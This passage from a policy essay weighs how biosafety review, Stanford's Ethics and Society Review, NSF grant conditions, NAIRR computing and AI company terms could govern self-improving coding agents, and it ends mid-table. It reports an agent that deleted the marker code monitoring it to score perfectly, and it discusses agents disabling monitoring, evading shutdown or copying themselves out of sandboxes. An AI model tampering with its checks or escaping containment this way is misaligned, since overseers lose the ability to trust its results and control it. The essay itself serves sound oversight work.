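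A university that breaks the rules may lose its current funding immediately and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers answered "no". Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that this could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it through false statements.

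How this will work in practice is still unclear. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, and kept research it had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until its own requirements were ready. In late November, the Harvard Medical School list showed no such guidance and still described the research as paused. The policy itself gives two deadlines for agency guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so an agency could argue that it has until mid-January 2027. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that they did not need to act immediately but should watch for work that might fall under the policy.

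The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research applies to proposals that include making or modifying a dangerous biological agent designed on a computer. It does not ban research done only on a computer, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described this as an attempt to clearly separate high-risk research from purely technological work.

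A self-improving coding agent is even further outside the policy's scope, since it has nothing to do with biology. Supporters of an AI committee can therefore copy the policy's procedure, but they can't cite the policy as authority for the committee.

The computational exemption could also count against them, since it may seem odd for a university to restrict software that edits itself when the government does not ban research on software that designs pathogens. But the reason for leaving computational biology alone does not fully carry over to self-improving agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that an AI-designed sequence has no practical use until somebody physically makes it. A screening policy of 5 November 2026 adds a check at that stage by requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic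 DNA from suppliers that vet customers and orders. An agent that learns to break into computers needs no laboratory to do harm.

### What would replace the list of dangerous agents

A self-improving agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and its abilities depend on both. A list of AI models with stronger models in higher risk groups, the natural counterpart to a list of pathogens, would therefore miss improvements that come from the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score more than doubled while its model stayed the same, so a research group that registered only the model at the start would have understated the agent's ability by the end.

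Such a list would also go out of date quickly, as the Mendel Gödel Machine's high starting scores on a small open-weight model suggest. Pathogens also change, but last year's risk group is usually still about right.

Biologists have had some of the same trouble. The 2026 policy moves from a list of organisms to an assessment of risk, and NIH has asked for comments on whether risk groups are still useful when researchers genetically modify an organism. For a new organism with no established classification, the NIH draft would require the IBC to ask NIH for a containment level before approving any work with it.

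An AI committee could likewise classify the whole agent by its measured abilities. The research group would test the first version on tasks such as finding security flaws, repeat the tests at intervals, and stop for a new review if the score crossed an agreed threshold. This is better than a list of models, but it depends on good tests and on someone choosing the threshold. An IBC can refer a hard case to NIH, and a university AI committee would need a similar body to turn to. That is a good reason to keep Jordan's federal tier, even though the body it was modelled on no longer exists.

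### Containment when the agent is software

Sandboxes are the obvious substitute for biosafety laboratories. Jordan proposed manuals for containing AI but did not write one. A simple containment scale might start with an ordinary machine that records every action. The next level could be a sandbox that connects only to approved services, and the strictest could be a machine with no outside connection.

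The strictest level would exclude any project that uses a company's model over the internet, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The research group would have to run an open-weight model on its own processors, and would lose the safeguard of a supplier that could close its account. A sensible committee might therefore prefer one monitored connection to complete isolation, at least for some projects. Biosafety levels rarely involve this trade-off, because a sealed laboratory does not rely on an outside company to run its experiments.

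The analogy is weaker still once something leaves the laboratory. A technician can find a missing vial by counting the ones in the freezer, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a folder of code. If the code reaches a public website, strangers may have thousands of copies before anyone notices. The release may also be deliberate, since computer scientists often publish their code with their papers. Keeping pathogens inside the building is much of an IBC's job, but an AI committee that secures the sandbox would not prevent deliberate publication, which may be the more likely kind of release.

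Supporters can reply that dual-use policy already covers information, which is as easy to copy as an AI agent. The 2026 policy counts information hazards among the possible consequences of research, and its risk plans can include cybersecurity, limits on sharing technology and advance notice to journals. An AI committee could similarly approve an experiment on condition that the group publishes its findings but withholds the most capable agent. If nobody can recall an agent once it is released, that is also a reason to review the project early.

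A copied scaffold does nothing without a model and a computer to run it, and I find no exact biological parallel for this.

Someone who stole a scaffold would still need an account with a model company, or a downloaded model and the processors to run it. This limits the damage from a leak, but the protection weakens each time a stronger open-weight model is released.

### Experiments of concern

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy transfer better than the list of organisms or the containment levels. Four have plausible counterparts:

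| Outcome for a biological agent | Possible counterpart for a self-improving agent |
| --- | --- |
| Becomes more harmful | Gets better at breaking into computers |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Disables monitoring or avoids being shut down |
| Spreads more easily | Copies itself to machines outside the sandbox |
| Infects new hosts | Keeps its abilities when it moves to a different model or operating system |

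The other three, which concern immunity, susceptible populations and extinct organisms, have no obvious equivalent.

The agent that deleted its markers fits the second row, because it stopped the researchers' detector from working. It would not meet the policy's other condition, since evading a detector in a test of three tasks has no significant consequences for society. A committee using both conditions could have asked for better logging without treating the project as dangerous, which seems a proportionate response.

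Applying the first row would be harder. Most biologists are not trying to make an organism more capable in general, but improvement is the purpose of a self-improving agent, so a rule against any gain in ability would cover the entire field. Skill at fixing software may also help an agent attack it. The committee would therefore have to name particular abilities and judge how likely the agent was to acquire them. The test in the 2026 policy is whether people with relevant expertise would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. This test works only if the experts broadly agree.

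A remaining objection is that a committee can review the first agent but not the ones the run will produce. Biosafety committees face a similar problem with serial passage, in which researchers grow a virus through a succession of hosts or cell cultures and let selection change it. The researchers choose the procedure but not the mutations. The NIH draft counts stable genetic changes produced by passage as genetic modification, so they would come under review like changes a scientist designs.

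The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive works in a loosely similar way. A committee could approve the procedure, limit the number of generations and specify which results must stop the run. The main practical difference is speed, since an agent can go through many generations over a weekend. A program would therefore have to enforce the stopping rule, and the agent must not be able to edit that program.

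## The case for ethics review before a university releases its own grants

A university that awards its own AI research grants can withhold the money until a project has had an ethics review. Stanford has done this since 2020. Researchers chosen for a grant from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) receive no money until they complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which considers a project's possible harms to society.

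In an email about a failed grant application, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) deal with risks to human subjects but not to human society. Her fellow applicant Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he turned the remark into a plan for tying ethics review to grants. Most AI research at Stanford never went to an IRB, but its researchers still needed funding.

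### From the statement to the money

Applicants start with a page on what could go wrong. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, an early set of instructions, has them describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a design that applies the principle. Stanford insisted on commitments because, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR*, early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

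The review then goes like this:

1. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ESR panel only the ones it wants to fund.
2. At least two panelists read each proposal and its statement. One represents the broad field and the other brings a different perspective. Each writes comments and gives a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"), which the applicants never see.
3. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It then decides which ones to recommend straight away and which applicants must respond first. Everyone gets the written comments.
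4. Applicants who must respond send a written reply, which can include new commitments. The panel's chairs handle this exchange, and the first comments are anonymous, so that panelists don't fall out with colleagues whose work they criticise.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. An early panel drew on nine departments, from computer science and medicine to anthropology and philosophy. The panel could recommend against a grant, but if it and the researchers could not agree, HAI's leaders would decide.

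### Results from the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, or 39% of the total. Three seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed projects. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered, apparently 26 people in all. All were willing to go through the review again, about 18 of them even if it was voluntary. Fifteen, or 58%, said it had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample is small, *Ethics and society review*, the version that the journal PNAS published in December 2021, gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Four of the six respondents whom the panel had asked for a response,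 or 67%, reported that influence.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. Six said it was too early in their projects to tell, though they expected some effect. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data the panel asked about.

One substantial change was to a project by Sarah Billington's team, which was designing buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff, so the team expanded its research on privacy, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021).

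These figures are all self-reported, and the study had no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review. A few researchers said they had applied partly because of the review, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared about ethics. All the participants worked at one university. The designers of the review also wrote the study, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

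The panel's written comments are better evidence that the review adds something, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The risks they added most often were harm to particular groups of people (11 projects), dual use (eight), and failure to involve a wide enough range of people in the design (eight). The comments are not evidence of whether raising these risks prevented any harm.

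### The review after five years

Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a response to the NSF's request for views on research ethics, reports that by November 2024 the ESR panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million in funding. That is a little over 30 proposals a year, so the review had lasted but had not grown much beyond its pilot. Its designers had expected growth to be difficult, and suggested in 2021 that staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which might halve the number that professors had to read.

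Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, and errors by the AI system itself, including malfunctions, in 34%. According to the submission, when no reasonable safeguard is enough for the level of risk, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, then informs the funder. The submission contains no information on how often this has happened, or how often researchers kept their commitments.

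The Stanford group advised the NSF to build on its existing application and review process. Applicants who describe their project's benefits to society could describe its possible harms in the same place. The NSF could add one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. Those reviewers would ask whether the project had a way to detect harm and whether the team was qualified to deal with it.

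The requirement still applies to HAI's seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) and *2026 Seed Grants* each offer about 25 one-year grants of up to $75,000 and require a one-page ESR statement. HAI also lists the panel's recommendations among its criteria for choosing projects. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had also asked for reviews outside the formal grant process.

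### A proposal for a self-improving agent

A $75,000 seed grant could pay for a self-improving agent. After HAI's infrastructure charge, $69,444 remains, which is enough for three runs like the Darwin Gödel Machine's on SWE-bench.

The early ESR instructions would fit such a project badly. They limit the statement to risks that arise after the research is complete, such as commercial use, and leave risks during the research to the IRB. This division makes sense if only participants are at risk during a study. But if an agent escaped its sandbox during a run and damaged a stranger's server, the harm would fall outside both reviews. Stanford could close this gap by rewriting a few lines of the form, since no regulation sets the ESR's scope.

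With that change, a statement for something like the Darwin Gödel Machine might include these commitments:

| Risk | Principle | Commitment | What HAI could check after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone uses the finished agent to attack software | Publish the method without the most capable agents | Withhold any agent that passes an agreed hacking test | Public releases, but not private copies |
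| The agent alters the code that monitors it | Keep monitoring out of the agent's reach | Send the logs to a separate machine | Nothing, unless someone inspects the setup |
| The agent reaches outside systems during the run | Allow only the connections the experiment needs | Block all others and stop the run if the agent tries one | Network records, if the group keeps them and hands them over |
| The agent becomes far more capable than the proposal described | Test abilities during the run as well as at the end | Return to the panel if a score crosses a set threshold | Only the scores that the group reports |

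The panel could also ask the group to recruit a computer-security researcher, since helping applicants find collaborators is already part of the panel's job. It would have more trouble judging how the finished agent might be used, because a general coding agent has no particular setting. Stanford HAI said in its submission to the NSF that reviewers make more progress when they examine a technology in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a school, than when they examine it alone.

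An earlier case suggests how the panel might handle misuse. Researchers wanted to build models that interpret satellite images and similar data for work on sustainability. They acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panelists pointed out that this was an assumption and that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project go ahead without requiring a reply. A university group could make a similar argument about a self-improving agent, since companies already sell powerful coding agents, and on this precedent the argument might well succeed.

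In the other case, the panel pushed the researchers harder. They had proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the statement that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel encouraged them to go further, so they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the ESR voluntarily, which led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is probably the best example of what guided reflection can achieve, though it depended on researchers who wanted to solve the problem.

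Once HAI has paid, it has little contact with the experiment. Seed-grant recipients must send a final report within thirty days of the project's end. The 2026 call says the report should cover findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the ESR commitments. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for researchers to update their ESR statements in annual grant reports, but on a one-year grant that update would probably arrive after the agent had finished running. Meanwhile, the group could switch to a stronger model or open up network access without the panel knowing.

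### Reflection or refusal

The ESR's designers see a recommendation against funding as a last resort when long discussion has produced no workable plan. They want the panel to coach researchers, although they found that professors naturally slip into acting as reviewers. They also worry that heavily regulated review leads researchers to satisfy the rules without thinking much about the problem. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who helped design the ESR, said in HAI's 2021 account that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher", who should have good reasons for them.

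There is a good practical argument for this approach with self-improving agents, because the group that builds an agent knows far better than any panel what the agent can edit and which machines it can reach. Researchers have a reason to share this knowledge if they expect help, but to play it down if they expect a veto. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because a panel would read the statement and nobody wanted to be embarrassed by missing an obvious one. Two hours of similar work by the people who built a sandbox might well reveal more gaps than a committee meeting would.

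The researchers were fairly open to a veto. Twenty of the 26 survey respondents agreed at least somewhat that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and only one disagreed. Several interviewees wanted to allow this only after a documented attempt to work things out. Engineers were more hesitant, and one feared that funding decisions would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. A medical researcher was unsure how much authority the panel deserved, because it would face no consequences if a project it had approved later caused harm.

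The main objection to guided reflection is that researchers can easily break a promise that nobody checks. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that too light a touch could reduce the process to "ethicswashing", the appearance of ethics without the substance. Similar complaints about research ethics predate the ESR. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that reviewing studies before they start has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that ethics bodies should also review studies afterwards. Coaching can also be combined with oversight. i2Insights (2026) lists a "learning hub" as one possible future for ethics boards, offering coaching and repeated check-ins alongside formal oversight.

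I think the objection is right about self-improving agents, because the panel reviews an agent that the run will soon replace. But this is a reason to add monitoring, which would not require a panel veto. HAI could pay for a short first run, have someone compare the logs and a sample of the agent's edits with the ESR statement, and then release the rest of the grant. This would take less work than monitoring most research, since an experiment like the Darwin Gödel Machine records its history as it runs.

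## The case for conditions on US federal grants and public computing

The National Science Foundation (NSF) can hold researchers to a promise for longer than Stanford can with its one-year seed grants. An NSF grant often lasts three years or more, the university draws the money as it spends it, and the lead researcher reports to NSF every year. NSF could therefore set a condition that still applies while an agent is rewriting itself.

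It could do so, or enforce what it has set, at five points:

1. In a solicitation, or call for proposals, NSF can add requirements to its general guide. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the call for an organisation to run its computing programme, told applicants to follow both.
2. In merit review, outside experts assess the proposal. A programme officer, the NSF scientist who manages a group of grants, then recommends whether to fund it.
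3. The award terms bind the university, which accepts the grant on the researcher's behalf.
4. Annual and final reports go to the programme officer for approval.
5. NSF can suspend or terminate the grant.

The first two points work only for experiments that researchers have already planned. A run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's is cheap enough that a group could think of it in the second year of a grant and pay for it without a new application. Universities need NSF's approval to change a project's scope or objectives, and that might cover a group that proposed an agent that edits its scaffold and later let the agent retrain its own model. But the lead researcher first decides whether the change is big enough to report, while award terms would apply whether or not it was reported.

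### Broader impacts

Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on its broader impacts and on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge. In a 2017 law, Congress listed seven aims for broader impacts:

- making the US economy more competitive
- improving the public's health and welfare
- supporting national defence
- strengthening partnerships between universities and industry
- developing a skilled scientific and technical workforce
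- improving public understanding of science
- widening participation in science and engineering

All seven are benefits, and an applicant only has to make a good case for some of them. The builders of a self-improving coding agent could promise cheaper software for industry and good training for several graduate students. Leaving out what a thief could do with the agent would not count against them.

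A reviewer may still raise a risk, since both criteria include whether the research plan is well reasoned. But NSF turns down most proposals, and an applicant who discloses a risk without being asked gives reviewers a reason to prefer another proposal. NSF could reduce this problem as Stanford does, by requesting a statement of risks only from applicants it already intends to fund. There would also be far fewer statements to read.

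NSF's broader impacts criterion is more likely to move away from covering possible harms than toward it. The National Science Board (2026), which sets NSF's policies, found both of NSF's review criteria appropriate but wanted clearer guidance, especially on broader impacts. Its December 2025 report on merit review recommended renaming that criterion "societal benefits", according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*. The new name would describe what the criterion already rewards, and would make it a little harder to argue that an account of possible harms belongs under it.

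### The research-ethics section of the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress has separately told NSF to consider risks in the research it reviews. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, titled "Research Ethics" (NSF, 2024), requires NSF to bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into merit review, partly because many concerns may appear "as early as the basic research stage", according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024). This description fits self-improving agents, one of which has already disabled a detector in a university experiment.

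In September 2024, two years after the CHIPS and Science Act became law, NSF asked the public how it should respond to Section 10343 of the Act. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) contained seven questions and allowed up to 4,000 characters for each reply. The first question asked people to describe risks from current or emerging research that might concern their community, profession or organisation. COSSA's *Deadline Extended* reports that NSF later moved the deadline to 13 December because people wanted more time.

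One reply was the Stanford group's proposal for a statement of possible harms. FASEB (2024), a federation of biological and biomedical societies, instead suggested adding ethical, social, safety and security material to the existing training in responsible conduct. NSF could then require trainees on fellowships and key staff on research grants to take that training. Training is cheaper, and it would reach people who think of a risky experiment halfway through a grant. However, it would leave NSF with no record of what any group planned to do about its agent.

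There is little sign that NSF has adopted either proposal across the agency. Its current guide for applicants and grant holders, NSF 24-1, took effect in May 2024, before the letter. NSF has since issued two supplements. In the first, which took effect in December 2025, NSF announced that it would defer a new edition it had already prepared, because the White House budget office was about to rewrite the government-wide rules on grants.

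NSF announced a draft replacement in June 2026 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists the changes that matter most to researchers, and a statement of risks to society is not among them. Conduct training expanded to cover research security (mainly protection from foreign interference), export controls and disclosure, but a researcher could complete all of it without learning anything about containing an agent.

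NSF has archived the 2024 letter and a call for proposals under its Ethical and Responsible Research programme, which funded studies of research ethics. Agencies routinely archive old pages, so this does not prove that NSF has lost interest, and archiving a letter does not repeal section 10343. Supporters of a risk statement can therefore argue that Congress has already given NSF the instruction it needs, which Jordan's proposed federal committee never had.

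### Conditions that NSF already imposes

NSF relies heavily on certification, in which a university promises that something is true and NSF usually accepts the promise without checking it. The *Subject Index* for NSF's current guide lists several certifications, which suggest different ways to write a clause on self-improving agents.

A university certifies to NSF that it has a plan for training in responsible and ethical conduct, covering the students, postdoctoral researchers and senior staff on its NSF grants. NSF doesn't approve the plan but may ask to see it. A similar promise about agents would be easy to obtain but would show very little, because a university could keep it by adding a half-hour online module.

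The university promises to follow the federal policy on dual-use work in the life sciences and takes responsibility for identifying projects that fall under it. Cobb notes that the June draft replaced the term "dual use research of concern" with "dangerous gain of function" to match the 2025 order that led to the new life-sciences policy. NSF can keep its text short because another document defines the research. No equivalent federal policy defines a dangerous agent, so an AI clause would have to contain its own definition.

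The certification for off-campus research is a better model. A university that sends researchers into the field must have a written plan for a safe working environment and give it to the team before they leave. The requirement depends on the activity rather than the discipline, and it involves no committee. Nobody can closely supervise a long agent run once it starts either, so there is a good reason to settle the rules first.

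NSF also has a procedure for reviewing security before it makes an award. Cobb reports that under the draft, NSF would pilot a framework called TRUST in place of its old practice of returning some proposals unreviewed over security concerns. NSF introduced TRUST in 2024, starting with quantum research, and said it covers foreseeable national-security concerns as well as researchers' foreign ties. An agent that might learn to attack computers would arguably raise such a concern. But if the staff mostly check foreign appointments and funding, they may not be the right people to assess a sandbox.

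NSF has shown that it can add terms quickly. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes terms that NSF, NIH and other agencies have recently added on diversity programmes, foreign influence and other federal priorities. NSF recipients must certify that they will not take part in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott". Some agencies' certifications cover the whole institution as well as the funded project. Constitutional limits apply to all such terms, but NSF's lack of a term about agents is clearly not due to the paperwork of adding one.

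These promises also carry legal risk, as Hunton warns that universities face growing exposure under the False Claims Act. That risk gives administrators a strong reason to check the safeguards before they sign. But if the clause is vague, it also gives them a reason to tell researchers to avoid all self-modifying code, even when it is harmless.

### Suspending or ending a grant

The government-wide rule on ending grants is 2 CFR 200.340. An agency can terminate an award if the recipient breaks its terms or if both sides agree, and the recipient can also withdraw. The remaining ground, 200.340(a)(4), is disputed. It lets an agency end an award that no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities, provided that the award's terms say so (FASEB, 2026).

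If a funded agent rewrote the code that monitors it and the researchers kept the run going, they would probably break no grant term unless the grant had a clause on agents. NSF would have to argue that the project no longer fits its priorities, or invoke a general power to protect the government's interests. With a clause, the university would be in breach, and NSF could use its ordinary procedure for breaches. NSF's latest draft makes written notice and a chance to correct the problem standard practice. A clause would therefore also protect researchers, who would know in advance what could end their grant.

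Ending awards on the ground of agency priorities has become much more contentious since August 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to rewrite the grant rules so that agencies could end awards for convenience and senior appointees would approve new ones, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*. OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed the new rules on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rules would let agencies end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", a phrase that the law-firm summary *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* traces to the order.

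A funding law signed in September bars OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that in early November more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that NSF and other agencies were copying the delayed rule anyway.

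NSF's June draft listed "changes in priorities" as a reason to end a grant, but the revised October draft dropped it. Knott (2026), in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, and van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, reported the change in mid-November.

FASEB welcomed the change but pointed out that it may not achieve much. The draft still refers to 2 CFR 200.340 without specifying a version, so a final OMB rule could apply to NSF grants automatically. NSF could also still suspend or terminate a grant immediately in the "interest of the government", which the draft doesn't define. FASEB wants NSF to define the phrase and to limit immediate action to documented emergencies, such as fraud or threats to safety or national security. An agent attacking outside computers would meet that test, so the narrower wording wouldn't weaken a safety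 clause.

A broad power to end grants would let NSF act on safety concerns without proving a breach, but officials can also use it against any subject they dislike. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes a May 2025 message in which an official linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. The White House's top science adviser later told Congress that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds, and a spokesperson said the records did not contradict him. Researchers who remember those cancellations may well see a loosely worded safety clause as another pretext for cancelling grants. NSF could reassure them by naming the exact events that count as a breach.

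Cutting off funding also does not stop the agent. If NSF suspended a grant on a Friday afternoon, an agent on a university machine could keep running all weekend unless the university or whoever operates the machine stopped it.

### NAIRR

Public bodies sometimes operate the computers that researchers use. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on 1 September that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads NAIRR's new operations centre, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre runs the national portal, coordinates the organisations that supply resources, and trains users. NSF says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over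 25 private-sector partners, some of which contributed computing or models.

NSF can set conditions on NAIRR computing directly. In its call for the operations centre, NSF specified that the operator would build NAIRR's framework to requirements set by NSF and other federal partners. A new requirement could therefore apply to everyone who requests computing through the portal, including researchers who get their salaries and student funding elsewhere.

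Researchers request computing time on a monthly cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells help with grant applications. Reviewers of computing requests usually consider whether the project suits the machine and whether the amount of time is reasonable. Adding a question about self-modification would take them little extra work, since 800 projects in 32 months is about 25 a month and most applicants would answer "no".

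In January 2023 the federal task force that planned NAIRR recommended regular training for users and an ethics advisory board to work with the operator on criteria for evaluating proposed research and resources. The criteria were to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A project that gave an agent people's medical records would have raised questions under them, but one that gave an agent access only to its own source code probably would not have. When NSF announced the operations centre, it promised "governance and accountability" but didn't mention an ethics board.

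The announcement also contains no condition on autonomous or self-modifying agents, and neither do the NSF certifications described above. This is only weak evidence that NAIRR's detailed terms of use lack one, and the computing centres and companies that supply NAIRR can set their own terms. Academic computing centres generally forbid users to break into other systems, share accounts or use the machine for anything except the approved project. Those rules would cover an agent's attempt to read another group's files, but an agent that only rewrote its own scaffold would not break them.

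Staff at a computing centre can end a program within minutes and lock the account running it, which a programme officer can't do. Many academic machines also limit a single job to about two days, after which the group must submit another. The Mendel Gödel Machine's 96-hour run would have stopped at least once on such a machine. Before letting the next job start, the centre could run its own check that the agent had not tampered with its monitoring. This check would have to be automatic, because researchers often use scripts that resubmit jobs automatically.

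### A sample condition

The following text is an illustration. NSF has not proposed it.

> This condition applies whenever software in the project changes its own code, instructions, training data or weights, runs from the changed version, and can contact any computer other than the one it runs on. Before the first run, the lead researcher gives the university a plan of up to two pages listing what the software may edit, which outside systems it may contact, which safeguards it must not alter, and what will stop the run. Someone outside the research group, with experience in computer security, inspects the setup and confirms in writing that it matches the plan. The group stores every version of the software, and a record of every outside connection, where the software cannot alter them. The university keeps these files for three years after the final report. If the software alters a listed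 safeguard or contacts a system outside the plan, the group stops the run and tells the university and the programme officer within 24 hours. The group restarts the run only after the programme officer agrees in writing. The university certifies in each annual report that the group has met this condition.

The definition describes what the software does and avoids the words "artificial intelligence", partly to exclude ordinary AI research and partly because federal vocabulary is changing. An order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" and called for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* reports that NSF already uses the new term in a student competition. A clause that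 depended on either term might soon need rewriting.

If NSF had funded the Darwin Gödel Machine, the condition would have applied, because the agent used commercial models over the internet. The condition would not apply to a group that ran an open-weight model on one disconnected machine, or to a program that only redrafts an answer.

A programme officer could easily confirm that the plan, the inspector's letter and the annual certification exist, but would find it much harder to confirm that they are accurate. The officer may be an expert in programming languages who manages dozens of other grants and works hundreds of miles from the machine. The letter could look the same whether the inspector spent a day testing the sandbox or ten minutes talking to a colleague.

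The officer has more ways to check the third point, since federal agencies have a right to see records that relate to a grant. NSF could audit a sample of projects, as the life-sciences policy allows for researchers who answer "no". The group could also send NSF a daily hash of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later edited them. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the logs after that day, but not that they were complete.

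Weights are harder to store than scaffolds. A model with 35 billion parameters takes about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 80 versions would need about 5.6 terabytes. A university can afford that, but the officer can't read weights, so they would have to rely on test results and on the group having chosen good tests.

The fourth point depends on somebody noticing, as Zhang and colleagues noticed the deleted markers. A less careful group might see only a perfect score and have nothing to report. Deleting the marker code would also have been reportable only if the group's plan had listed that code as a safeguard. If the group had treated it as part of the test, it would not have had to tell NSF, which seems reasonable for so small an experiment.

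Unplanned connections are the easiest breach to verify if someone other than the group keeps a record. On a NAIRR machine, the computing centre can log traffic, and the programme officer could ask its staff to compare their log with the group's. For a workstation in a professor's office, there is no second record unless the university monitors its network.

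## Access terms that AI companies set for academic researchers

A company that sells access to a model can set conditions for anyone who uses an account, and it can stop a self-improving agent as quickly as a computing centre can by closing that account. When a university laboratory depends on a company's models or chips, those conditions become part of the laboratory's working rules, even though nobody at the university wrote them. This dependence is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a programme to give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

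OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is a fairly typical contract. Whoever clicks "I agree" for a university confirms that they have the authority to do so, and the university becomes responsible for everything that happens under its account. The agreement incorporates OpenAI's usage policies, so the laboratory must also follow them. ConductAtlas, a service that archives company terms, lists a later version dated 1 January 2026 in *OpenAI Business Terms*, with similar grounds for suspending a customer.

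The university also takes on some financial risk. If an outsider brings a claim against OpenAI over an application the university built, the university must cover OpenAI's losses. A self-improving agent that calls OpenAI's models would count as such an application. The 2025 agreement caps most damages at a year's fees, but it does not cap this obligation. University lawyers therefore have a reason to ask about the agent's sandbox even if no committee does.

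### Four access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give researchers free use of their models, but researchers do not need to be accepted into either programme to run an experiment. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) states that researchers can open a paid account immediately, without contacting the company. Anthropic normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in credit, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets a maximum of $1,000. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about 22 times as much, so a group repeating it would pay for most of its usage as an ordinary customer.

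Google and NVIDIA offer hardware. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Google's *FAQ* says the chips are ready within minutes after a researcher accepts an invitation. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* on inference and agents offered academic grants of up to 30,000 hours on H100 processors, enough to repeat the Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run 39 times.

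| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
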